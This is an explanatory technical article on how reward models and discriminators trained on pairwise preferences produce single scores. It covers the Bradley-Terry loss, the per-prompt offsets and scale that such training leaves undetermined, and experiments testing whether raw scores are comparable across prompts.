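# Interpreting absolute scores from reward models and discriminators trained on pairwise comparisons

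## How a model trained on comparisons comes to give single scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces human judges in this last step because people could not judge every response the language model writes during training.

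A discriminator works much like a reward model, but it is trained to score outputs from one source above outputs from another, such as real photographs above generated ones. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one to score answers from GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) above those from a smaller open model (the student) that was learning to imitate it, and used the discriminator's score as the student's reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on the same design. In this setting, an answer counts as good because the teacher wrote it, whether or not it is correct.

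Reward models and discriminators usually learn from pairs of outputs, labeled to show which one should score higher. The labels don't include a target score for either output. Yet the trained model gives a score to any single output, and people read those scores one at a time.

### From text to one number

A reward model is an ordinary language model with a different last layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. Its last layer uses the hidden state to predict the next token. A reward model instead has a much smaller last layer, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model reads the prompt and response as one text, and the number computed at the last token is the score. Huo, Wang and colleagues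 (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write this as r = hW, where h is the hidden state at the end of the response and W is the column of weights. The layer could also produce a number at every earlier token, but the standard method, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, discards those numbers in both training and use.

The size of the network varies widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model, while *OR Else* (2026) freezes a one-billion-parameter model and trains only a network of about a million parameters on top of it. Chi and colleagues started their discriminator as a copy of the student and added a layer of the kind just described.

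The raw score is the model's output before any subtraction or rescaling. It has no upper or lower limit; *CRISP* (2026), whose reward models also add a learned constant to the weighted sum, calls it an "unbounded scalar score". Huo and colleagues give a typical example, in which two responses answer a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. One is short and correctly states that they generate energy, while the other is long and wrongly states that they make proteins. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the correct response 1.23 and the wrong one −0.92. Whether the plus sign indicates approval and the minus sign disapproval depends on how the model learned to produce the scores.

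### Why people compare instead of rating

The most direct way to get a model that gives scores is to train it on a label or rating for each single output, by classification or regression. This is called pointwise training. Lambert, for example, describes "outcome reward models", which developers train to predict whether a solution to a problem is right or wrong. For qualities that are harder to check, most developers collect comparisons instead, because people are not very good at giving numbers.

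Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players using human comparisons between pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also ran the experiments without people, fitting the reward model either to the task's true rewards or to comparisons computed from those rewards. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably, they thought, because the rewards varied so much in scale. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. People's difficulty with absolute scores is therefore the main reason to use comparisons, but not the only one.

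The size of the human effect depends on the task. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person was randomly assigned either to put a number on every item or to pick the larger of two. The researchers converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. People who estimated distances between cities in numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for people who compared directly. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. For advertising taglines, where there is no right answer and "error" means disagreement between people, the rates were nearly equal (31% and 29%). Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things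 by first putting a number on each, since direct comparison should then have had no such advantage.

One problem with ratings is that people use the same scale differently, so one person's 4 is another's 3. Some hardly use the middle of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators with a five-point scale put over 85% of their ratings at 1 or 5. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert used both ratings and comparisons on one category of painting, so the two methods were tested with the same people and material. On a measure of agreement where 1 means identical rankings, the experts reached 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Comparisons gave a better order, but in "arbitrary units", and ratings were needed to tie that order to the experts' 1-to-5 scale.

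Comparisons are also noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in only 68% of them. Where they had first called one response only slightly better, the figure was 58.6%, not far above chance. Papers disagree somewhat about where comparisons help most. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and says comparisons are most useful for ordering close contenders, whereas *SoliReward* (2025) says annotators struggle with pairs of similar quality. Both could be right, because a close comparison is hard to make but perhaps still easier than giving two ratings precise enough to separate the items.

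A comparison doesn't record how good either item is. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that beats a very poor one by a wide margin but is still poor. Lambert makes the same point about language models, where the chosen response is better than the one shown beside it, but both may be wrong. The strength of a preference is often lost too, since some developers let annotators answer on an eight-point scale and then kept only which item won.

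### From a choice to a probability and a loss

Since the same person may choose differently on another day, a reward model predicts the probability of each choice. The formula nearly always comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 and whose model suits the ranking of players or sports teams from their matches. Each player i has a strength p_i, a positive number, and beats player j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, the formula becomes

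P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

Unlike a chess player, who plays many games, a response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) discuss this difference in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models, they count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. One comparison is too few to estimate a response's strength, so the reward model computes the score from the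 text, with the same weights for every response, and what it learns from one pair carries over to others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

The formula also rests on assumptions about people. Sun and colleagues give one set that leads to it: every response has a fixed value given its prompt, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Using a Gaussian curve instead gives a slightly different model, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience.

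To train the model, developers adjust its weights so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r_good − r_bad).

The difference in the parentheses, called the margin, is the score of the good (chosen) output minus the score of the bad (rejected) one, for the same prompt unless stated otherwise. A pairwise loss is one that depends on the two scores only through the margin.

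Suppose a person preferred response A to response B, and the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, a margin of 1.0. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 1 / 1.368, or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If another model scores the same two responses at 102 and 101, the margin, probability and loss are the same.

| Score of good output | Score of bad output | Margin | Predicted preference for the good output | Loss |
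|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 102 | 101 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The loss shrinks towards zero as the margin between the two scores grows, and it rises when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. It depends only on the margin, so scores around 102 can give the same loss as scores around 2.

Pointwise training usually uses a classifier's loss, which depends on each output's score and its own label of good or bad. For the bad output, the loss is 1.31 at a score of 1.0 and about 101 at a score of 101, so training would force the higher score down.

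Pair accuracy, the simplest summary of how well a model does on pairs, is the share of test pairs whose margin is positive. Guessing gives 50%. The small reward model in *OR Else* reached 60–61%, even on pairs from its own training data. Pair accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.01 counts as much as one with a margin of 10.

### Where people read the single number

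Huo and colleagues mention in passing that the loss concerns the ranking of two responses, but people use the trained model to score a single response. This mismatch is harmless for some purposes. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes several responses to one prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

Other uses take the score by itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to language models, the reward for a summary was the reward model's output for that one summary. The student of Chi and colleagues likewise receives the score of its own answer, and the formula no longer includes the teacher's answer, which was half of every training pair. (Some reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one Chi and colleagues used, then compare each score with those of other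 answers to the same prompt, so they do use differences between scores.) Developers plot average reward on dashboards to see whether a model is improving. They also filter data by score, which holds outputs for different prompts to the same threshold. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), for example, a language model compared documents in pairs, a direct Bradley-Terry fit rather than a neural reward model gave each document a score, and cutoffs at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles turned the scores into five quality labels. Percentile cutoffs depend only on the order of the documents, whereas a rule such as "keep everything above zero" also requires zero to have a meaning.

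In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds that one response beats another are the difference between their scores, r1 − r2. A single score is therefore the log odds of winning only against a response that scores exactly zero, and the training pairs don't determine which response that would be. The usual descriptions of the score make this easy to miss. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, describes a reward model that predicts the log odds that a summary is the better one. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero because the learning problem left the rewards' position "underdetermined". *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends judging a reward model by its pair accuracy on new data, its calibration (whether events it gives a probability of 73% happen about 73% of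 the time) and what happens when people use it.

Still, the scores depend on more than the loss. The same weights score every prompt and response, and raw scores might carry information that the training never required. This leaves open what a single score means, if anything, and what a margin between a known good output and a known bad one shows about whether the model can tell them apart.

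## What the pairwise loss leaves undetermined

Suppose a reward model scores a good and a bad response to each of two prompts. For prompt A it gives the good response 5 and the bad one 4. For prompt B it gives −2 and −3. Both margins are 1, so each pair has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.31, and the model ranks both pairs correctly. But a developer who accepts every response with a score above zero will accept the bad response to A and reject the good response to B.

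Other models could fit the same two pairs exactly as well. The table shows the effect of adding one constant to both scores for A and another to both scores for B.

| | Original scores | A lowered by 4.5, B raised by 2.5 | A lowered by 7, B raised by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, good response | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Prompt A, bad response | 4 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Prompt B, good response | −2 | 0.5 | 5 |
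| Prompt B, bad response | −3 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Loss for each pair | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Responses above zero | both for A | the good one for each prompt | both for B |

The training pairs give no reason to prefer one column over another, because "good" and "bad" here only mean better and worse than the other response in the pair. If A is an easy question that both responses answer correctly and B is a hard one that both get wrong, the original scores make the most sense. If the prompts are equally hard and only the good responses are correct, the middle column makes the most sense. The labels would be the same in both cases.

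### A free constant for every prompt

The example works for any number of prompts and any constants. Let c be any function of the prompt, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses y1 and y2 to the same prompt x,

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The pairwise loss, the pair accuracy and the ranking of responses within each prompt depend only on these differences, so they are the same for r and r′.

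The added amount c(x) is the prompt offset. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this proof for the predicted preference probabilities and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the offset can also come from a feature that all responses to a prompt share. For example, if every response to a French prompt is in French, a bonus for French text acts as a prompt offset. The proof also covers discriminators, as long as each pair compares a teacher's answer with a student's answer to the same prompt.

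Testing on new pairs doesn't reveal the offset, because adding the same number to both scores in a pair changes neither the loss nor the pair accuracy. Benchmarks such as RewardBench check whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt in the order people prefer, so they would give all three columns of the table the same result.

The training updates also show that the constant is free. At a margin of 1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.27 as the good score rises, and increases at the same rate as the bad score rises. These effects cancel when both scores rise by the same amount, so the loss does not directly push their average up or down. A learned constant in the last layer therefore has a gradient of exactly zero under a purely pairwise loss, and it stays at its initial value unless another part of training moves it.

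The network uses the same weights to score both responses, so an update that widens the margin between them usually shifts their average as well, and may shift the scores for other prompts. A trained model's offsets are therefore side effects of its starting weights and its training, though they need not be random. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that any regularity in scores across prompts must come from building reward models by fine-tuning a language model, since the Bradley-Terry loss does not require it.

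### Comparisons as links between scores

Another way to find the free constants is to draw the comparison graph, in which each response is a point and a line joins two points if some training pair compares them. Suppose that every response has its own adjustable score, not one computed by a neural network. If we fix the score of one response, the comparisons determine how far above or below it the responses joined to it should be, then where their neighbours should be, and so on along the lines. The comparisons give no information about how a response should score relative to the first if no chain of lines connects them.

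Similarly, if the members of two chess clubs never play each other, one could add 500 points to the rating of everyone in one club without contradicting the result of any game.

Even when the comparison graph is connected, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two usual conventions for fixing this constant, which are to make all scores sum to zero or to set one chosen item's score to zero. The data have no bearing on the choice. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) makes the same point using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine each combination of scores. For a connected graph, this matrix has a single zero eigenvalue, corresponding to the direction in which all scores rise equally. A graph in several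 separate pieces has one such direction for each piece.

The two responses in a preference pair nearly always answer the same prompt, so preference data for reward models usually split into many groups with no comparisons between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, for instance, trained some of their models on 6,667 pairs from 6,089 conversations in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses. If every response had its own separate score, the loss would leave at least 6,089 additive constants undetermined. In a dataset with exactly two responses to each prompt, the loss depends only on the difference between each prompt's two scores. This leaves one constant per prompt undetermined, which is half of the numbers needed to specify all the scores.

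Comparing a response to prompt A with a response to prompt B would link the two prompts' separate sets of comparisons, which is one way to determine the missing constants. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons.

Using the same weights for every prompt doesn't give a neural network's scores a common zero point across prompts. The network takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can learn to add an amount that depends on the prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and some assumptions about the true reward, a network's scores approach that reward up to an additive constant. Their proof relies on a bound on the error in the score difference between two compared responses. If all the comparisons are within prompts, the guarantee covers only differences within prompts, and the constant can still vary from one prompt to the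 next.

### The size of one unit

Unlike adding an offset, multiplying all scores by the same number changes the margins and hence the loss. A model with margins of 2 predicts that people choose the good response 88% of the time, and one with margins of 1 predicts 73%. If people choose it 73% of the time, the second model has the lower loss.

So noisy labels can fix the scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows what the unit then is by deriving the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model. That derivation uses a logistic distribution with an adjustable width s, which gives

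P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid((r1 − r2) / s),

and the usual formula is the case s = 1. Doubling every score and s together would leave all the probabilities as they were, so setting s to 1 is a choice of unit. Given that choice, a correct model and enough data, one unit of score is one unit of log odds. A margin of 1 corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the good response, a margin of 2 to 7.4 to 1, and a margin of 3 to about 20 to 1.

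These odds depend on the annotators as well as on the responses. Sun and colleagues represent the annotators' ability by a number b and assume they pick the truly better response with probability sigmoid(b × difference in quality). At b = 0 the annotators are guessing, and as b grows they approach perfect accuracy. A reward model fitted with the standard formula learns b times the difference in quality. If one group of annotators has twice the b of another, a reward model trained on the first group's labels will learn margins twice as large for the same responses.

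We cannot tell from comparisons alone whether labels are accurate because the annotators are able or because the responses vary widely in quality. Sun and colleagues show that when response quality follows a bell curve, the share of correct labels depends only on annotator ability, b, times the spread of that curve. The share is 67.5% when this product is 1, 77.8% when it is 2, and 84.3% when it is about 3.2. A dataset with 77.8% correct labels could therefore come from able annotators who judged similar responses or from less able ones who judged very different responses.

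The derivation also assumes the same amount of noise for every prompt, which is doubtful. People probably agree more often when comparing answers to arithmetic problems than when comparing poems. If so, a well-fitted model will have larger margins for arithmetic even when the responses differ no more in quality, and the unit of score will vary between prompts, as the zero does.

Evidence about how strong each preference is can help determine the scores. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use clues such as how quickly the person answered, and train the model to give larger margins to stronger preferences. They say that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of preferences by strength determines the scores up to a linear transformation, which still leaves a zero and a unit to choose. They therefore measure success by the correlation between true and predicted distances,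 which doesn't change when every score is doubled and increased by 5.

### Pairs that a model can rank perfectly

Noise can limit the scale of the scores only if the model gets some training pairs wrong. If three pairs have a margin of 1, a fourth has a margin of −1, and all the scores are multiplied by k, the average loss is 0.563 at k = 1, falls to a minimum of 0.562 at k = 1.1, and rises to 0.80 at k = 3. The best margin, 1.1, is the log of 3, which matches the 3 to 1 odds in the data. Beyond this point, larger scores raise the loss on the wrong pair by more than they lower it on the three correct pairs combined.

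Now suppose that all four margins are 1. The loss is 0.31 at k = 1, 0.13 at k = 2, 0.007 at k = 5 and 0.00005 at k = 10. Multiplying the scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite scale minimizes it. The same is true whenever every training margin is positive, because −log sigmoid(k × margin) falls for every pair as k grows.

Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite scores in 1957, for the case where each item has its own score. As *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explain, once a convention fixes the constant, a unique and finite set of best-fitting scores exists exactly when every item connects to every other through a chain in which people preferred each item to the next at least once. Otherwise, some group of items never loses to the rest, and the fit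 keeps improving as that group's scores move further above the rest. Some estimated probabilities then equal 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

A response that appears in only one pair, with one label, can't satisfy Ford's condition, because its single arrow points one way. A neural network can't adjust each score separately, so the corresponding condition is whether some setting of its weights ranks every training pair as labelled. The small network in *OR Else* was far from doing this. A network with billions of weights may well manage it by memorising the labels, including the mistaken ones. Once it does, scaling up all the scores reduces the loss further, even though the network has learned nothing new. In a model whose score is the weighted sum r = hW, for example, doubling the weights W doubles every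 score.

Scores stay finite in practice partly because the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows. It falls from 0.27 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so the scores grow more slowly, and training stops at some point. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The scale of the final scores therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the strength of the weight decay.

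Developers rarely consider the scale when choosing these settings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran 24 trials to tune their Bradley-Terry model and picked the settings with the best pair accuracy on held-out pairs, which were a single pass and a weight decay of 0.01. This procedure is normal, but pair accuracy is the same at every scale, so selecting on it can't favour a scale that matches how often people agree. Margins can therefore be much larger than the annotators' agreement justifies.

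### Why ratings and labels fix the level

Pointwise training removes the free constant because each output has its own target. In regression on ratings, the loss is the squared difference between score and rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split its average over the responses to one prompt into two parts:

average squared error = error within the prompt + (mean score − mean rating)².

An offset changes only the last term. Suppose annotators rate the two responses to prompt A at 3 and 2, and the model scores them 5 and 4. The margin is correct, so the error within the prompt is zero, but the mean score is 2 too high, so the loss is 4. Training lowers both scores by 2. The ratings also fix the scale, because the target for the margin is now the gap between the ratings.

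Keeping only the first part of this loss leaves (margin − rating gap)² / 4 for each pair. A model trained this way has a definite scale, in rating points, but its prompt offsets are as undetermined as under the Bradley-Terry loss. The offsets are undetermined because the loss only compares responses within a prompt, not because of the logistic formula.

In binary classification, the loss for an output with score r is −log sigmoid(r) if the output is good and −log(1 − sigmoid(r)) if it is bad. The score estimates the log odds that the output is good, so zero means an even chance. The next table gives the average loss for one good and one bad output at four score levels, with a margin of 1 between their scores in each case.

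| Good score | Bad score | Bradley-Terry loss | Classification loss | Squared error for targets 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 9 |

Classification also has the problem of scale. If a model gives every good training output a positive score and every bad one a negative score, scaling up all the scores always reduces the loss.

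Even when the loss fixes the level of the scores, what that level means depends on the labels. Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that treats every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad, and they interpret its score as the log odds of winning a random comparison. When every pair compares responses to the same prompt, each prompt supplies one winner and one loser, even if both responses are excellent or both are useless. A score of zero then marks the average response to that prompt in the training data, so a response can score above zero without being acceptable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a similar model by regression, with targets of 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected responses. Differences between prompts made up only 13% of the variance in its scores, the lowest figure among the six kinds of training they tried at that model size. For zero to separate acceptable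 responses from unacceptable ones, the labels have to apply one standard to all prompts, as "correct" and "incorrect" do for arithmetic.

### Which uses depend on the offset or the scale

Whether the missing constants matter depends on how one uses the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski work out how an offset affects several of the uses below. In the last column, all scores are multiplied by the same positive number and nothing else changes.

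| Use | Does a prompt offset change the result? | Does the scale change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n choice for one prompt | No | No |
| Policy updates from scores normalised within a group of responses to one prompt | No | No, if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation |
| Optimum of a KL-regularised objective | No | Yes |
| Mean score difference between two systems on the same prompts | No | Its size, but not its sign |
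| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes, unless the threshold is zero |
| Keeping the top fraction of a dataset that covers many prompts | Yes | No |
| Comparing averages over different sets of prompts | Yes | The size of the difference, but not its sign |

Best-of-n requires the least from the scores, because any transformation that preserves the order of the responses leaves the selected response unchanged. Sun and colleagues use this fact to argue for alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss, since a model used only to choose among responses doesn't need accurate probabilities.

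Reinforcement learning for language models often uses group-normalised updates. The algorithm samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each score, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For prompt A, the scores 5 and 4 become 0.5 and −0.5 after the subtraction and 1 and −1 after the division. For prompt B, −2 and −3 also become 1 and −1. Without the division, larger scores produce larger updates, much as a higher learning rate would. A drawback of the division is that, in a group of two, a margin of 0.01 produces the same update as a margin of 10.

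A KL-regularised objective rewards high scores but charges the language model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The charge is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the best possible policy, meaning the best probabilities for each response:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

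where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset multiplies the exponential and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x) / β), which cancels. The scale doesn't cancel, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With β = 1 and a margin of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the good response against the bad one by 2.7, and with doubled scores it multiplies them by 7.4. A developer who switches to a reward model with larger scores and keeps the old β will therefore get a policy that strays further from the reference. (The cancellation concerns the optimum. Large offsets can still make the individual updates noisier if the algorithm doesn't subtract a baseline first.)

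The same formula underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the margin, so DPO never has to compute it. People sometimes use the first term alone to score a single response. That score omits the last term, which depends on the prompt, so it needs the same caution as a reward model's output.

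We can use average scores to compare two systems that answer the same prompts. If one gives the good response to both A and B and the other gives the bad response to both, their averages are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1 in every column of the first table. Hasanaliyev and colleagues rely on a similar cancellation when they predict which of several language models will score highest on a prompt and send the prompt there. In another version, they subtract a penalty for the cost of running each model. The offset still cancels, but the scale now matters because they have to choose how many units of score a given saving is worth.

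A fixed threshold has no such protection, as the responses to A and B showed at the start. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds for six reward models, three of them trained on pairs, so that each model kept 30% of the responses in one half of a dataset. The same thresholds kept 26–35% of the other half, but five of the six models kept 46–60% of a second dataset. Better responses in the second dataset could explain some of that rise, but we can't tell from the raw scores how much.

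Dataset filters often keep a fixed fraction of responses, such as the top half, instead of applying a threshold. The selection then doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it still depends on the offset for each prompt. In the example with four responses, the filter would keep both responses to A under the original scores and both responses to B under the scores in the last column of the table. Offsets don't affect a filter that keeps the top half for each prompt separately, but such a filter also keeps responses to prompts for which every response is poor.

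Averages over different sets of prompts are the easiest to misread because they look like ordinary test results. Suppose one system gives the bad response to prompt A and scores 4, while another gives the good response to prompt B and scores −2. The system that gave the bad response leads by 6 points. Hasanaliyev and colleagues note that a model's expected score on a prompt is not identified under the Bradley-Terry model. Average reward can mislead in the same way if the mix of prompts changes during training. More prompts like A will raise the average even if the responses don't improve. Scoring every version of the language model on one fixed set of prompts removes this effect.

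## What raw scores carry across prompts in practice

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the pairwise loss. But in a trained model, these constants come from the same weights that separate good responses from bad ones, so they may follow a pattern and even be useful. For example, if a reward model scores every response to a prompt highly, they may all be good.

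A prompt's average score can be high because the responses are good, because the reward model adds a large constant for that prompt, or both. We can't observe this constant, the prompt offset, separately, so researchers have tested whether the averages are predictable and whether they agree with people's ratings.

### Predicting the average score from the prompt

If the offsets were random, a prompt's average score would be hard to predict from its text. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this with 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five open language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored the responses.

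The researchers then converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. They fitted a linear model on half of the prompts, using each prompt's embedding to predict the average score of one language model's responses to it. They tested the predictions on the other half.

R-squared measures how much of the variation in average scores the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the overall average every time, and negative for anything worse. On the new prompts, R-squared for the three reward models was 0.46–0.59 for OpenAssistant-RM, 0.29–0.45 for GRM-2B-RM, and 0.22–0.44 for InternLM-RM, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

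Some of this reflects differences between the four prompt categories, but within a single category, R-squared for OpenAssistant-RM was still between 0.19 and 0.50. The other reward models were less regular, and in some categories their averages were barely predictable. For InternLM-RM on instruction following, for example, R-squared ranged from −0.14 to 0.06.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar test on HelpSteer2 with six other reward models, and their predictions explained 7–31% of the variance in prompt averages. They had only two responses per prompt, which made their averages noisier, and they caution against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Prompt averages were partly predictable in both experiments, so the offsets are probably not just noise.

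Predictable averages don't make scores comparable across prompts, though. Suppose a reward model took 3 points off every response to a coding prompt. A linear model could easily identify coding prompts from their embeddings, so it would predict their lower averages well, even if the coding answers were as good as the rest.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used these predictions for the routing mentioned in the previous section, sending each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score minus a penalty for its size. Their router did better than both always using the same model and a control that shuffled the router's choices among the prompts. The shuffled choices had the same average penalty, so the router's advantage came from matching models to prompts. This is good evidence that one can predict which model will score higher on a prompt, but not evidence about offsets, which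 cancel when all the models answer the same prompt. The researchers measured success by the reward model's own score, though routing also worked in a further test on multiple-choice questions, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation, for why the averages are regular even though the loss doesn't require it. First, preference datasets usually have many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may learn a single scale for all prompts because that helps it generalise. Second, some kinds of response, such as refusals, may get low rewards in the training data whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts something in common.

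*Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning probably doesn't change which responses are helpful, so responses to the two versions should be comparable. The paper also warns that rewards might change abruptly from one prompt to another, but they seem not to for small changes in wording. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model reword the prompts in HelpSteer2, the scores of the same responses moved by only 0.12–0.23 standard deviations on average. Pairing the responses with unrelated prompts lowered their scores by 1.1–3.7 standard deviations.

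### Choosing responses from a mixed pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski developed a protocol called Poolwise to test whether the averages agree with human judgement. It pools responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and reports their average human rating. Developers filter training data in much the same way. Unlike pair accuracy, the result depends on the prompt offsets.

The main pool comes from HelpSteer, which predates HelpSteer2 and in which one annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. The pool contains 378 prompts with four responses each, and the filter keeps 454 of the 1,512 responses. Choosing at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing the highest-rated responses would give 3.73. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 3.20–3.33.

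This gain over random choice could have come entirely from picking the better responses to each prompt. To measure what the prompt averages contributed, the researchers had two small language models write six reference responses each to every prompt, then subtracted the average score of those twelve from the score of each response in the pool. This reference centering keeps the order of responses to the same prompt and changes only how responses to different prompts compare.

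In the earlier example, the responses to prompt A score 5 and 4, and the responses to prompt B score −2 and −3. A filter that keeps the top-scoring half of the four responses keeps both responses to A. If the reference responses average 4.5 for A and −2.5 for B, centering subtracts those averages and leaves scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, so the filter keeps the higher-scoring response to each. This improves the selection if A's high scores came from an arbitrary offset, but makes it worse if both responses to A were better than either response to B.

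On HelpSteer, centering was a mistake for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating of kept responses | Change after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3 | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 |

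Models trained on pairs generally lost more from centering than models trained on ratings, even though nothing in the pairwise loss fixed their offsets. Familiarity with the data doesn't explain all of this. ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral had HelpSteer in their training data, and Skywork-V2-Qwen3 may have had it, but Tulu-3 was trained on neither HelpSteer nor HelpSteer2 and still lost 0.15 points.

For Skywork-V2-Qwen3, centering replaced half of the selected responses. The new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, which lowered the average for the whole selection by 0.33 points. For every model, centering led to fewer responses being selected from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and more from the third with the worst-rated.

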